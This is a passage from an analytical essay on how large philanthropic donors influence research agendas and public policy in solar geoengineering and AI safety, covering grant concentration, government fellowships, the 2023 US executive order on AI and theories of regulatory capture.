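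The modelling category is also loose, because Sanborn and Sapinski put a physical science project there if its description did not mention laboratory work, outdoor tests or monitoring equipment. Counting grants gives a small project the same weight as a large one. Among grants with published amounts, modelling received about 32 per cent of the money and outdoor experiments about 40 per cent. Those figures cover only government grants, because Simons and Degrees do not publish their amounts.

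Governments paid for all six of the governance and ethics projects that Sanborn and Sapinski counted, five of them through ARIA. Private donors also paid for work on governance, but seldom through grants for specific research projects, which are all the count covers. The count is therefore weak evidence that private donors avoid asking who should control the technology. In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave general funding to the Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment, an academic group concerned with governance, and also supported the Climate Overshoot Commission, an international body. Its grants to UCLA came before the period the count covers.

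The table offers better evidence about what happens when a new funder arrives. If ARIA's grants are excluded, modelling makes up 77 per cent of the remainder, only one project concerns governance, and nobody pays for outdoor experiments or monitoring. Even this is not a true counterfactual, because ARIA may have displaced some grants that others would have made. But its grants differ so much from the rest that it very probably changed the research agenda. ARIA was also the largest single funder in these data, so a dominant funder can sometimes broaden a field.

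### AI safety: evaluations and a shared culture

The nearest equivalent for AI safety is *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024. Its author spent a few hours sorting Open Philanthropy's grants by research topic, usually going by the grant's name alone. Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants for 2024 totalled $28 million by then, and 68 per cent of the money went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do. Most of these grants came from one call for proposals on benchmarks for large language models.

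Money for everything else fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83 per cent in two years. The author worried that very little money was going directly towards making AI systems safe. That judgement depends on treating tests as preparation for safety work, but a company that delays a model because of a test result might reasonably count the test itself as safety work.

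The analysis is useful as evidence of agenda influence because it shows a mechanism. A donor issued a call, and most of its technical money for the year went to that call. But the analysis covers one donor's spending, not how researchers used their time, and some of them may already have been building benchmarks. Nobody appears to have published a comparable breakdown for a later year, and Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget has grown so much since then that the 68 per cent figure is out of date.

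A research fashion can also have several sources. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour by tracing the internal parts that produce each output. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes its popularity to the leaders of the AI company Anthropic "and associated grantmakers", according to Transformer. University researchers have their own reasons to join in. "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients", Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in a 2024 paper. A company, a donor and a supply of students all made the field more popular, and it would be hard to say how much each contributed. Transformer receives most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, so at least one grantee has felt free to publish criticism of the donor's field.

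In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues analysed the field's online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these sustain an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members then carry their ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a warning about intellectual monoculture from the study, and notes how heavily the community relies on trust and reputation.

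Ahmed and colleagues described this community in depth and deliberately left out parallel groups, including researchers who study the present-day harms of AI, so they cannot say whether researchers in a field with many donors would think more diversely. Scientific fields commonly have their own forums, jargon and prizes.

The culture seems to have come before the dominant donor. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace much of it to two research organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005. Both were working long before Open Philanthropy's first AI grant, and researchers still use concepts the two organisations popularised, such as "alignment" and "corrigibility" (a system's willingness to let people correct it). Open Philanthropy's money may still have helped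 to preserve this way of thinking by allowing the field to grow quickly without having to persuade university departments or public research councils.

### The argument for discovery

Large donors influence research agendas, though nobody has measured how much. It doesn't follow that they should have less influence. In *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?*, the political theorist Rob Reich concedes that foundations give rich people an outsized voice, answer to hardly anyone and receive tax subsidies, but he still thinks they can serve democracy. An essay of his, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013), gives two reasons. The pluralism argument is that foundations weaken government orthodoxy by giving more people a say in which public goods exist. The discovery argument is that they can take risks over a longer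 period than companies or elected officials can.

Reich relies mainly on discovery in his later book *Just Giving*. Stanford PACS's page on *Just Giving* describes the aim as long-term innovation that improves a democracy's capacity to experiment. CSIP's review of *Just Giving* adds that he defends foundations only in roles that neither the state nor the market is likely to take on, including justice between generations. Applied to research, the argument needs four premises:

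1. Governments and markets neglect some valuable work because it is risky or slow to pay off.
2. Foundations can do this work because they do not depend on voters or customers.
3. They use that freedom to try things and learn from the results.
4. The public can then judge the results and adopt what works.

Both fields were neglected, but not completely. Accounts differ on who paid for solar geoengineering before 2020. SRM360 finds that governments provided most of the money in the 2010s. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, *Whose Climate Intervention?* (Surprise and Sapinski, 2022) instead traced most of the funding from 2008 to 2020 to the technology and finance sectors and a few billionaires. Either way, the total was tiny and the subject was politically awkward. In AI safety, American federal agencies have had "a limited appetite for alignment research", according to Transformer.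 Companies do pay for safety research, so the market mainly neglects work that they would not want to fund or publish. Neglect is therefore a stronger argument for donors who back independent research than for donors who duplicate what companies already do.

Foundations' patience is harder to assess. Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines*, a reply to Reich, reports that 90 per cent of American foundations have no expiry date, which gives them time that politicians lack. Open Philanthropy funded AI safety for seven years before ChatGPT made the subject popular. But most of the grants that support researchers are much shorter. Simons committed to five years of geoengineering research and Quadrature to three, which a public research council could easily match. A government can also copy some of a foundation's freedom to take risks, as Britain did when it designed ARIA to fund research that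 might well fail.

Learning from results is the weakest point for AI safety. Some of the dangers that worry its donors may appear only in future systems, so researchers get little feedback on which strategies work, as Campos and Schiff point out. A benchmark can show that a model has a dangerous skill, but a grant meant to prevent a catastrophe in ten years won't have a clear result next year. Geoengineering has a similar problem with the effects of full deployment, but its smaller questions are easier to settle. A laboratory can measure how a particle scatters light, and modellers can use the measurement whatever they think of the technology.

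Public money followed in both fields, though donors cannot take all the credit. ARIA announced £57 million for climate cooling in 2024, and Britain's Natural Environment Research Council promised £10 million the next year. ARIA also paid the Degrees Initiative to help build an open collection of climate data on developing countries. An organisation that Open Philanthropy had supported for a decade gained a government funder, which is close to what Reich hopes for. But ARIA's £57 million programme could have come about without private donors, because of earlier public funding, worsening climate change and ARIA's willingness to take risks. In AI safety, Britain's AI Safety Institute opened eight years after Open Philanthropy's first grant but only a year after ChatGPT, so the timing does not show how much the grants contributed.

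The evidence therefore partly supports each premise, but it makes a stronger case for a foundation starting a field than for it remaining the largest funder. Reich's own pluralism argument counts against a dominant donor, because a hundred foundations with different ideas can offset a government's orthodoxy, but a single very large one may replace it with its own. Discovery also works better when several funders experiment, because one funder's mistaken theory then affects only part of the field.

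### Accountability and the collapse of FTX

Some of Reich's critics doubt that the benefits justify the donors' power. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* replies that pluralism and discovery may only "mitigate somewhat" the harm that plutocratic institutions do. A reviewer of *Just Giving* asks why thousands of small donors could not pool their money for risky experiments without giving anyone so much power. Small donors could hire experts to judge technical proposals, as large donors do. It would be harder for them to raise enough money for an obscure problem, and both fields were obscure when their large donors arrived.

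A foundation doesn't depend on voters or customers, so it can back an unpopular idea, but it can also persist with a bad one. The only remaining check is self-restraint. Karnofsky, for example, paused the geoengineering inquiry in 2013 after experts expressed misgivings. Open Philanthropy went further in 2023 and ran a contest for arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The contest drew 135 entries. Open Philanthropy also gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risks that Open Philanthropy had not funded. Paying for criticism is better than discouraging it, but the donor still set the questions, chose the winners and could ignore the answers.

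Donors can also disappear. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put a large amount of money into effective altruism and AI safety through the FTX Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of his exchange's foundation. The fund announced a competition with prizes from $15,000 to $1.5 million for work on the future of AI. FTX filed for bankruptcy that year and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* saying that the prizes would probably never be paid and suggesting that entrants submit their work to Open Philanthropy's contest instead.

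The collapse of FTX is a hard case for both sides. A grantee that relied entirely on FTX lost all its funding, which is an argument against depending on one donor. But FTX was one of the new donors that were supposed to make AI safety less dependent on Open Philanthropy, and a grantee that had stayed with Open Philanthropy was safer. After the collapse, Open Philanthropy could take over some of FTX's projects, and the field became more concentrated again.

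Suppose any large donor has a 5 per cent chance of failing within some period. With one donor, the field has a 5 per cent chance of losing all its money. With two equal donors that fail independently, the chance of losing everything falls to 0.25 per cent, but the chance of losing exactly half rises to 9.5 per cent. The expected loss is 5 per cent of the money in both cases. A second donor therefore makes failures more frequent but smaller. This is usually better for the field, because a surviving donor can rescue the most important half of the work.

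Geoengineering has not had a collapse of this kind, but much of its private money could end when the Simons and Quadrature commitments run out. ARIA could also lose its budget or change its priorities after an election.

### Two Coefficient Givings

The adviser who recalls the anxious strategy meetings would rather have two donors of Coefficient Giving's present size in 2027 than one twice that size. The two could back up each other's grantees and correct each other's mistakes. The adviser runs a consultancy and a fund that might benefit if donors spread their money, and admits to the conflict of interest.

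If Coefficient Giving were split into two equal funders with the same total budget, the concentration index for AI safety philanthropy would fall from about 5,400 to 2,800 on the 2025 figures. But if the two funders' staff held the same opinions, and both funders relied on the same advisers and the Moskovitz–Tuna fortune, almost nothing else would change. They would fund the same projects and reject the same applicants, and a fall in the value of that fortune would hurt both.

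How much the split achieves depends on how often the two halves would disagree. Let q be the chance that either funder accepts a given proposal. Let r be the correlation between their decisions, from 0 if they judge independently to 1 if they always agree. The chance that at least one accepts is:

q + q(1 − q)(1 − r)

A proposal with a 30 per cent chance at each of two funders has a 51 per cent chance of being accepted by at least one if they judge independently. The chance falls to 34 per cent if the correlation between their decisions is 0.8, and to 30 per cent if they always agree. Since the total budget is fixed, extra acceptances mean smaller grants or fewer grants to other projects, so the gain from having two funders is a wider variety of funded work.

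Two funders with identical values might still disagree, because one reviewer may be tired, misread an application or dislike an applicant. A separate team would catch some of those errors, but not a blind spot that both teams acquired from the same movement. The grantmaker census matters for this reason, despite its flaws. New funders that recruit from the same few organisations as Coefficient Giving will probably disagree with it less than their number suggests.

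Disagreement among funders also makes it more likely that one of them will back a harmful project. If each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of two independent funders will is almost 4 per cent. This is the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic person decides because any one of several people can act alone. The proposal's author accepts the objection but thinks that a handful of funders can manage the risk by sharing their assessments, and that a lone funder also makes mistakes, with nobody to point them out. However, sharing assessments makes the funders' decisions more alike, so it reduces variety as well as risk.

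ARIA is a real example of this. It was a new funder with its own staff and public money, and it judged differently from the rest, accepting outdoor experiments that none of the other research funders in the Böll data were supporting. Supporters can call this discovery, while opponents can call it the unilateralist's curse because, in their view, one willing funder was enough to bring the experiments closer.

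A new AI safety donor could test how much variety it adds by judging a sample of proposals that Coefficient Giving has rejected, without knowing the reasons for rejection. If it also rejected nearly all of them, its money would still protect grantees against the loss of one fortune, but it would hardly help researchers with unusual ideas.

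## How grants turn into public policy

Donors seldom give money to the people who write laws. They pay for work that may reach those people later, and the route has up to six stages:

1. Research: a donor pays for studies that give a government something to act on.
2. Expert report: a respected body reviews the studies and recommends a policy.
3. Convening: funders or their grantees bring researchers and officials together, often to agree on priorities.
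4. Staffing: people whose salary or training a donor has paid for go to work in government.
5. Legislation or executive action: Congress passes a bill, or a president issues an order.
6. Public money: the government starts paying for the work itself.

The stages can come in a different order, and other causes may contribute to each. A donor has changed policy only if the government would have acted differently without its grants.

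### Education, staffing and lobbying

In the United States, charities may educate officials as much as they like, and they may argue for a conclusion if they set out the facts fully enough for readers to judge. Tax law defines lobbying as trying to influence legislation, for example by asking a member of Congress to support a bill. A public charity may do a limited amount of it. A private foundation, the kind of charity usually set up with one family's fortune, pays a penalty tax on lobbying but can give general support to a charity that lobbies. Groups that lobby regularly must also register and report what they spend.

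The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows who work in Congress or federal agencies, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

Under these rules, public lobbying figures miss much of the policy work that donors pay for. The tax definition of lobbying covers only legislation, so a charity can ask the White House for an executive order without using any of its lobbying allowance. A fellow who helps a senator draft a bill isn't lobbying either, because the fellow works for the senator's office.

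### SilverLining and Congress's first geoengineering money

SilverLining is a small, donor-funded group that campaigns for research on solar geoengineering. Its executive director, Kelly Wanser, introduced the idea to Jerry McNerney, a Democratic congressman from California, at an event on Capitol Hill, as E&E News reported in July 2023.

In December 2019 Congress set aside at least $4 million for stratospheric research at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), including assessments of "solar climate interventions". MIT Technology Review's *The US government has approved funds for geoengineering research* (2019) describes this as the first such funding. Federal agencies had spent small sums on SRM a decade earlier, so the new step was Congress itself reserving money for the subject. The same week, McNerney introduced a bill to give NOAA a formal programme and the power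 to review other groups' experiments. Wanser had advised his office on the details, but the bill did not pass.

In the *Submission to the House Select Committee on the Climate Crisis*, advocates had asked for $15 million for NOAA in the same budget. The House then proposed raising the $4 million to at least $9 million, according to AIP's *FY21 Budget Outlook*. NOAA received $9 million for 2021 and $9.5 million for 2023. Much of the work is basic atmospheric science, such as studying the particles already in the stratosphere. Researchers would need to understand those particles before anyone could sensibly consider adding more.

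Public and private money also reached some of the same institutions. In October 2020 SilverLining announced $3 million for five research programmes. One was at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, which the National Science Foundation funds (Federal Laboratory Consortium, *NCAR, NOAA lead efforts to understand risks and benefits of solar geoengineering*, 2020).

The National Academies published a proposed research agenda in 2021, after the first public funding. McNerney had earlier introduced legislation directing the National Academy of Sciences to propose one. The National Academies' committee recommended spending $100–200 million over five years across several agencies, including on small outdoor releases of material. In *NASEM Recommends a Federal Research Program on Climate Intervention*, Wanser and Wong call SilverLining "a driving force" behind the effort to launch the study.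 They endorse the study's main recommendations and suggest that philanthropy could pay for critical early work in the meantime.

A group that campaigns for a study can later cite the study's conclusions as independent support. The conclusions may still be independent, since the committee wrote them and SilverLining claims credit only for getting the study started. SilverLining exerted its influence by putting the question to an authoritative body when the answer could affect budgets.

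McNerney also secured a provision in a spending bill that required the White House to produce a research plan. The plan appeared on 30 June 2023, and SilverLining welcomed it the same day. But the White House added that it had no plans for a comprehensive research programme. E&E News then asked nearly two dozen members of Congress about the subject. Many had not heard of it, and none said they had helped order the plan. McNerney, who had retired that January, would not name the colleagues who had supported him.

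SilverLining spent $320,000 on lobbying in 2022, more than the World Resources Institute and some other large environmental groups. In 2023 it called for $2.6 billion a year in new money for basic climate research. NOAA's $9.5 million was less than half the lower figure the National Academies had recommended, equivalent to $20 million a year. The campaign won a small budget and two official documents but didn't build much support in Congress.

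SilverLining probably made some difference. Congress had considered geoengineering before SilverLining existed. The House science committee worked on a report with its British counterpart in 2010 and returned to the subject in 2017 under a Republican chairman, but neither effort led to a dedicated budget. Congress provided one within about two years of SilverLining's founding, and the legislator most involved had learned of the idea from SilverLining's director.

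Donors may also have influenced Congress through the research they funded, since private research can create a reason for public funding even if nobody involved lobbies for it. McNerney argued that the federal government should take the lead because other research was already moving forward. The most prominent example was Harvard's planned balloon experiment, and Gates and Open Philanthropy helped fund Harvard's programme.

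### Advocacy groups and the Reykjavik summit

Geoengineering's advocacy and awareness groups rely on private money, as such groups probably do in most causes, because governments rarely pay groups to lobby them. The Heinrich Böll Foundation counted payments instead of dollars and included groups that offer neutral information, so its finding can't show how much of the money pays for lobbying. There were only seven advocacy and awareness groups, and they received 27 per cent of all private payments, so the loss of a few donors could end much of the advocacy. SilverLining does not itemise the grants it makes to others.

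Donors also pay for the field's meetings. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people from six continents went to Reykjavik in October 2026 for a closed-door summit on deliberate intervention in the climate. Advanced Research for Climate Emergencies (ARC), an initiative of the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, organised the summit.

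ARC's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit* lists several philanthropic sponsors, including the LAD Climate Fund, the Navigation Fund and Outlier Projects. Coefficient Giving, Simons and Quadrature are not among them. But the summit's partners included the Degrees Initiative and a UCLA institute, both part of organisations that Open Philanthropy has supported, as well as SRM360 and the Environmental Defense Fund. Sponsors and partners designed and led the sessions, so some of the summit's funders also chose its topics.

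In *The State of the ARC, Fall 2026*, Martin, Elliott and van Osdol (2026) hoped that participants would "align on a shared agenda" of needs and priorities. A shared agenda can prevent duplication, and officials may find it easier to fund a field whose members agree on what they need. But a shared agenda can also make the organisers' preferences look like a consensus.

One participant, the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), gave a mixed account of the event. DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, by Peterson and Talati, welcomes the wider interest but notes that people from the Global South were a small share of attendees, although ARC had offered travel funding. It also describes pressure from some participants to speed the field up "with fewer constraints". This criticism suggests that the summit did not produce simple agreement. It is too early to tell whether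 any government will act on the discussions.

### Horizon's fellows

AI safety donors have put more effort into staffing. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people in technology policy and pays for them to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became its first group of fellows. Horizon's founders started the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy, before they set up their own organisation.

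By October 2023 Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows, Politico reported. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for companies that build advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows had worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments.

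Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the White House's 2022 proposal for an AI bill of rights, feared that Congress would deal with AI only once and might focus on speculative dangers when it did.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the fellowship does not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk, or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said his organisation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. However, a 2022 Open Philanthropy document had said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though it also said candidates need not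 share any particular worldview. Even without screening, a programme that advertises through a donor's networks may attract people who agree with the donor.

The senators' offices said they made their own decisions. Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's said the biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a semiconductor and science law. All of them have reason to play down outside influence, but their replies are specific, and the number of fellows on Capitol Hill isn't enough to disprove them.

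Horizon kept growing after the Politico report. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Two fellows' profiles on its website mention work on export controls that limit sales of advanced chips to China, a policy many people in effective altruism support. Both fellows received offers to stay in government. But a source close to the institute said fellows held a wide range of views, and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

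Zwetsloot says that government offices would ideally have their own permanent experts and that fellowships fill the gap. Congress could hire such experts, but until it does, outsiders will supply the expertise. The practical choice is often between a donor-funded fellow and a briefing from a company that wants to avoid regulation.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND, a large policy research organisation, received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI, and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. He had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House.

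That April a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. He wrote that it was not a RAND report. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said the plan wasn't final. He also said Open Philanthropy's money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations because strict rules stop funders from influencing its analysis.

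President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required companies training the most powerful models to report to the government and share safety test results. At an internal meeting that month, according to the Washington Examiner, Matheny said that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week.

That remark is the best evidence of a link between the grants and the order, but it is inconclusive. "Informed" could mean that RAND researchers proposed the reporting rule or merely that officials read their papers. Matheny was speaking at a RAND meeting, where he had reason to stress RAND's importance. It is also unclear from the remark whether Open Philanthropy's grants paid for the relevant analyses, or whether RAND would have done them with other money.

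The order also dealt with discrimination, privacy and the effects of AI on workers. The donors' critics wanted the government to address these problems, and the donors' concerns did not displace them, at least in this document. Congress never passed the licensing plan, the most ambitious proposal that Politico linked to researchers funded by Open Philanthropy.

### Who paid for Biden's AI adviser

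Before he ran RAND, Matheny founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which had $97 million from Open Philanthropy and hardly any other funding. He held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022 and, while there, brought in Benjamin Buchanan, one of CSET's senior staff, to work on AI policy. The Washington Examiner described this appointment in April 2026, using documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Its article, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, says Buchanan helped to restrict exports of advanced chips to China.

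Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he was at the White House, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers paid for his work there. Donors, by contrast, pay the salary of a Horizon fellow in Congress for the length of the fellowship. Open Philanthropy had helped fund the institution where Buchanan built his expertise and where Matheny got to know his work.

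Buchanan told the Examiner that he had complied with the law and the ethics rules and took direction only from the president and his senior aides. He also pointed out that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledges that a donor may simply support people who already share its views. The export controls also had strong backing from officials who worried about China's armed forces, and the first Trump administration had restricted sales to Huawei, a Chinese technology company, before Buchanan took the job.

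Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected to such appointments in a series of letters in 2024. He claimed that AI fellows were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders, naming Moskovitz. Critics call this kind of influence "capture". The documents show who hired Buchanan and who paid him, but contain no example of a donor asking him to do anything.

### Did donors buy the policies?

If buying a policy means giving an official money in return for a decision, nothing in either case shows that it happened. A weaker claim is that the grants caused policies that governments would not otherwise have adopted. To judge it, let p₀ be the chance of a policy without the grants and p₁ its chance with them. If the grants could only have helped, the chance that they made the difference to a policy that was in fact adopted is:

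(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Some invented numbers illustrate why a small group can matter more to an obscure budget item than a rich foundation does to a major presidential decision. Suppose a presidential order on AI had an 80 per cent chance of being issued without the grants and a 90 per cent chance with them. If it was issued, the chance that the grants were decisive is about 11 per cent. Suppose NOAA's first $4 million had a 5 per cent chance of being approved without SilverLining and a 25 per cent chance with it. If the money was approved, the chance that SilverLining was decisive is 80 per cent.

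Some AI order was surely likely, because ChatGPT had made AI a political subject and the White House had published its own proposals before ChatGPT's release. The case for donor influence is stronger for particular provisions. An order drafted without RAND or CSET might have said less about dangerous capabilities and the largest models, although people from companies and universities were raising the same concerns.

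Open Philanthropy's chief executive has claimed that policymakers would have been slower to act without its grantees, while its spokesman stressed the organisation's distance from Horizon's fellows. Both statements can be true if the donor increased the supply of experts without telling them what to recommend. The donor would still have influence in that case, because choosing which kinds of expertise to expand affects what officials hear.

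Better evidence would come from drafts of the order and records of who proposed each clause. For Horizon, researchers could compare congressional offices that received a fellow with offices that wanted one and didn't get one. Comparing them with all offices without fellows would mislead, because members already interested in AI are more likely to ask for a fellow. If the offices that wanted a fellow and didn't get one introduced bills similar to those from offices with fellows, the fellows would have added technical skill without changing the direction of policy.

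### What happened to the policies

President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. But the AI safety institute that the Commerce Department had set up after the order continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2025 the administration also rescinded a rule from Biden's last days in office that covered chip exports to most of the world, but it kept older controls on sales to China.

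Federal policy on the companies that build the most advanced AI now relies largely on voluntary commitments. Some states have gone further, including California, which passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The Trump administration has tried to limit state rules, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge those that conflict with his AI policy.

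Interest in the donors' concerns also continued after the change of party in power. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in 2025 to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. The Senate added it to its version of the annual defence act, but Congress left it out of the final law.

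Geoengineering has fared worse. SRM360 counts less than $400,000 in American government commitments for 2026 onwards, while Britain accounts for 94 per cent of government money committed to the field. The American figure may rise, because Congress sets budgets a year at a time and SRM360 counts only money already allocated. Even so, it is a steep fall from NOAA's $9.5 million in 2023.

The federal government now also polices small private releases. In April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from Make Sunsets, a start-up that sells "cooling credits" and had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide from balloons. The company was still launching balloons in February 2026, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*.

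Several states have banned geoengineering altogether, starting with Tennessee in 2024, then Florida and Louisiana in 2025. Much of the support for these bans comes from people who believe aircraft trails are secretly sprayed chemicals, or "chemtrails". Wyoming Public Media's *'Chemtrail' legislation ban is nixed, but cloud seeding approval moves forward* (2026) reports that one proposed ban in Wyoming failed by 24 votes to 38 in February 2026. A separate resolution asking Congress to act also failed, because it won 33 votes to 29 but needed two-thirds.

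The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) opposes state and federal bans on research. The federation's *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) praises Alaska for turning from a ban to close oversight. The federation was also a partner in the Reykjavik summit, so it has a stake in the field's future.

### Did the donors make the policies easier to reverse?

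Politicians can use a donor's role to discredit a policy, as Cruz's letters show. But the 2024 Republican platform gave other reasons for repealing Biden's AI order: that it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump revoked it on the same day as dozens of Biden's other orders, most of which had nothing to do with AI or its donors. Any president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, so the AI order would have been vulnerable whoever had helped to write it.

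The same caution applies to NOAA's money, which Congress had to renew in each budget. Climate Solutions News' *Losing Sight of the Sky* describes a wider retreat at NOAA that threatens climate data in general, so geoengineering research would probably have lost money even if nobody had heard of SilverLining. People who believe the chemtrail theory mainly accuse the government, so replacing donors with public money would hardly reassure them.

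Private backing may have done more harm where researchers also kept their plans secret. E&E News' *Researchers quietly planned a major test to dim sunlight, records show* describes a cloud-brightening programme with billionaire backers, some federal money and SilverLining as a partner. After a setback at its test site in Alameda, California, records revealed that the team had planned a much larger experiment, with effects on clouds that would be visible from space. GAO, the congressional watchdog, attributes the cancellation of other experiments to public concern about safety and ethics. This suggests that people may object to such plans whoever pays, and secrecy gives them another reason to distrust the researchers.

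The geoengineering campaign's narrow base of support better explains what happened in Congress. The campaign relied heavily on McNerney, who saw no champion to replace him when he retired. Horizon, by contrast, placed people with both parties, and some stayed in government after their fellowships ended. Opponents of a policy that depends on one sympathetic legislator or president can simply wait for that person to leave office.

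To find out whether the donors' involvement itself mattered, researchers could compare policies with similar legal forms and partisan support, some known as donors' projects and some not. If the policies known as donors' projects ended sooner, and their opponents had cited the donors before deciding to repeal them, that would be evidence that the involvement mattered. To isolate the effect on opinion, researchers could show legislative staff the same proposal, tell half of them that a billionaire's foundation had paid for the work behind it, and ask all of them whether they would keep the policy after an election.

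## What critics mean by capture

Senator Cruz was accusing donors of capture when he complained about the AI fellows they funded. Capture means steering a public or scientific body towards a private interest and away from its purpose. A donor who changes a policy or a research agenda has influence, but has not captured the body if the change serves that purpose, which makes capture harder to prove than influence.

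### Regulators, outlooks and research fields

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that established companies often want regulation because licences and similar rules can keep out competitors. Suppose a licensing rule is worth $50 million a year to each of four companies and costs 200 million consumers $2 each. Consumers lose twice as much as the companies gain, but each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly any consumer has reason to fight the rule over $2.

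Other scholars have since applied the term to industries that get rules weakened or persuade officials not to enforce them. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for all these cases, provided the industry's influence produces a policy against the public interest.

In 2013, the legal scholar James Kwak described a subtler form called cultural capture. Officials are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people in their social networks, or people whose status they respect. Nobody has to pay the officials, and they may sincerely believe they are serving the public, so cultural capture is hard to distinguish from honest agreement.

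A donor captures a research field when its money steers researchers towards the donor's private interest and away from useful or accurate answers. Wei and colleagues describe a related category, academic capture, in which companies influence academics who then influence officials. But many donors have nothing to sell. If a donor wants only to prevent a catastrophe, and the field exists for that purpose, the donor's choice of topics is agenda influence, even if it chooses badly. It becomes capture when another interest, such as the donor's investments or reputation, pulls the work away from that goal.

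### What a proof requires

The most careful definition comes from Carpenter and Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They say that regulation is captured when it is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself". New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes their complaint that most people who allege capture make no effort to establish what caused the policy. Applied to donors, their definition requires evidence of four things:

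1. Interest: the donor gains privately from a particular outcome.
2. Means: the donor has a way to bring it about, and uses it.
3. Shift: policies or research differ from what they would have been without the donor.
4. Departure: the difference makes the result worse for the public.

Critics usually have good evidence of the donor's interest and means, because grants and fortunes are documented. They have much less evidence of a shift away from the public interest, since showing one requires knowing what would have happened without the donor. People who disagree about the technology will also disagree about what counts as such a shift. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers can infer the public interest from the laws Congress has passed, then ask whether a regulator has carried out the intent of those laws. This works for an agency with a clear legal mandate, but AI safety research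 has no comparable mandate.

Moss and Carpenter also distinguish two degrees of capture. Weak capture makes a regulation less useful to the public than it could have been, while strong capture makes it harmful on balance. If the best possible rule would be worth $100 million to the public, a rule worth $60 million after lobbying is weakly captured, and one that leaves the public $20 million worse off is strongly captured. They suspect strong capture is far less common.

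The distinction matters for donors because their critics often want them to stop funding the field. A field that a donor has steered towards second-best questions may still be better than no field, so only strong capture would justify ending the funding without a replacement.

### The charge against geoengineering's donors

The fullest case for capture in geoengineering comes from two political economists, Kevin Surprise and J. P. Sapinski. They reject the popular idea that solar geoengineering is a ploy by oil companies. Surprise and Sapinski, in *Economic interests and ideologies behind solar geoengineering research in the United States*, argue that technology and finance fortunes support it to "buy time" for gradual, market-led climate policy. They call this a potential compromise between investors in green technology and the fossil-fuel industry, since both would avoid a sudden transformation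 of the economy. Sanborn and Sapinski extended the argument to 2025 in their report for the Heinrich Böll Foundation. It runs roughly as follows:

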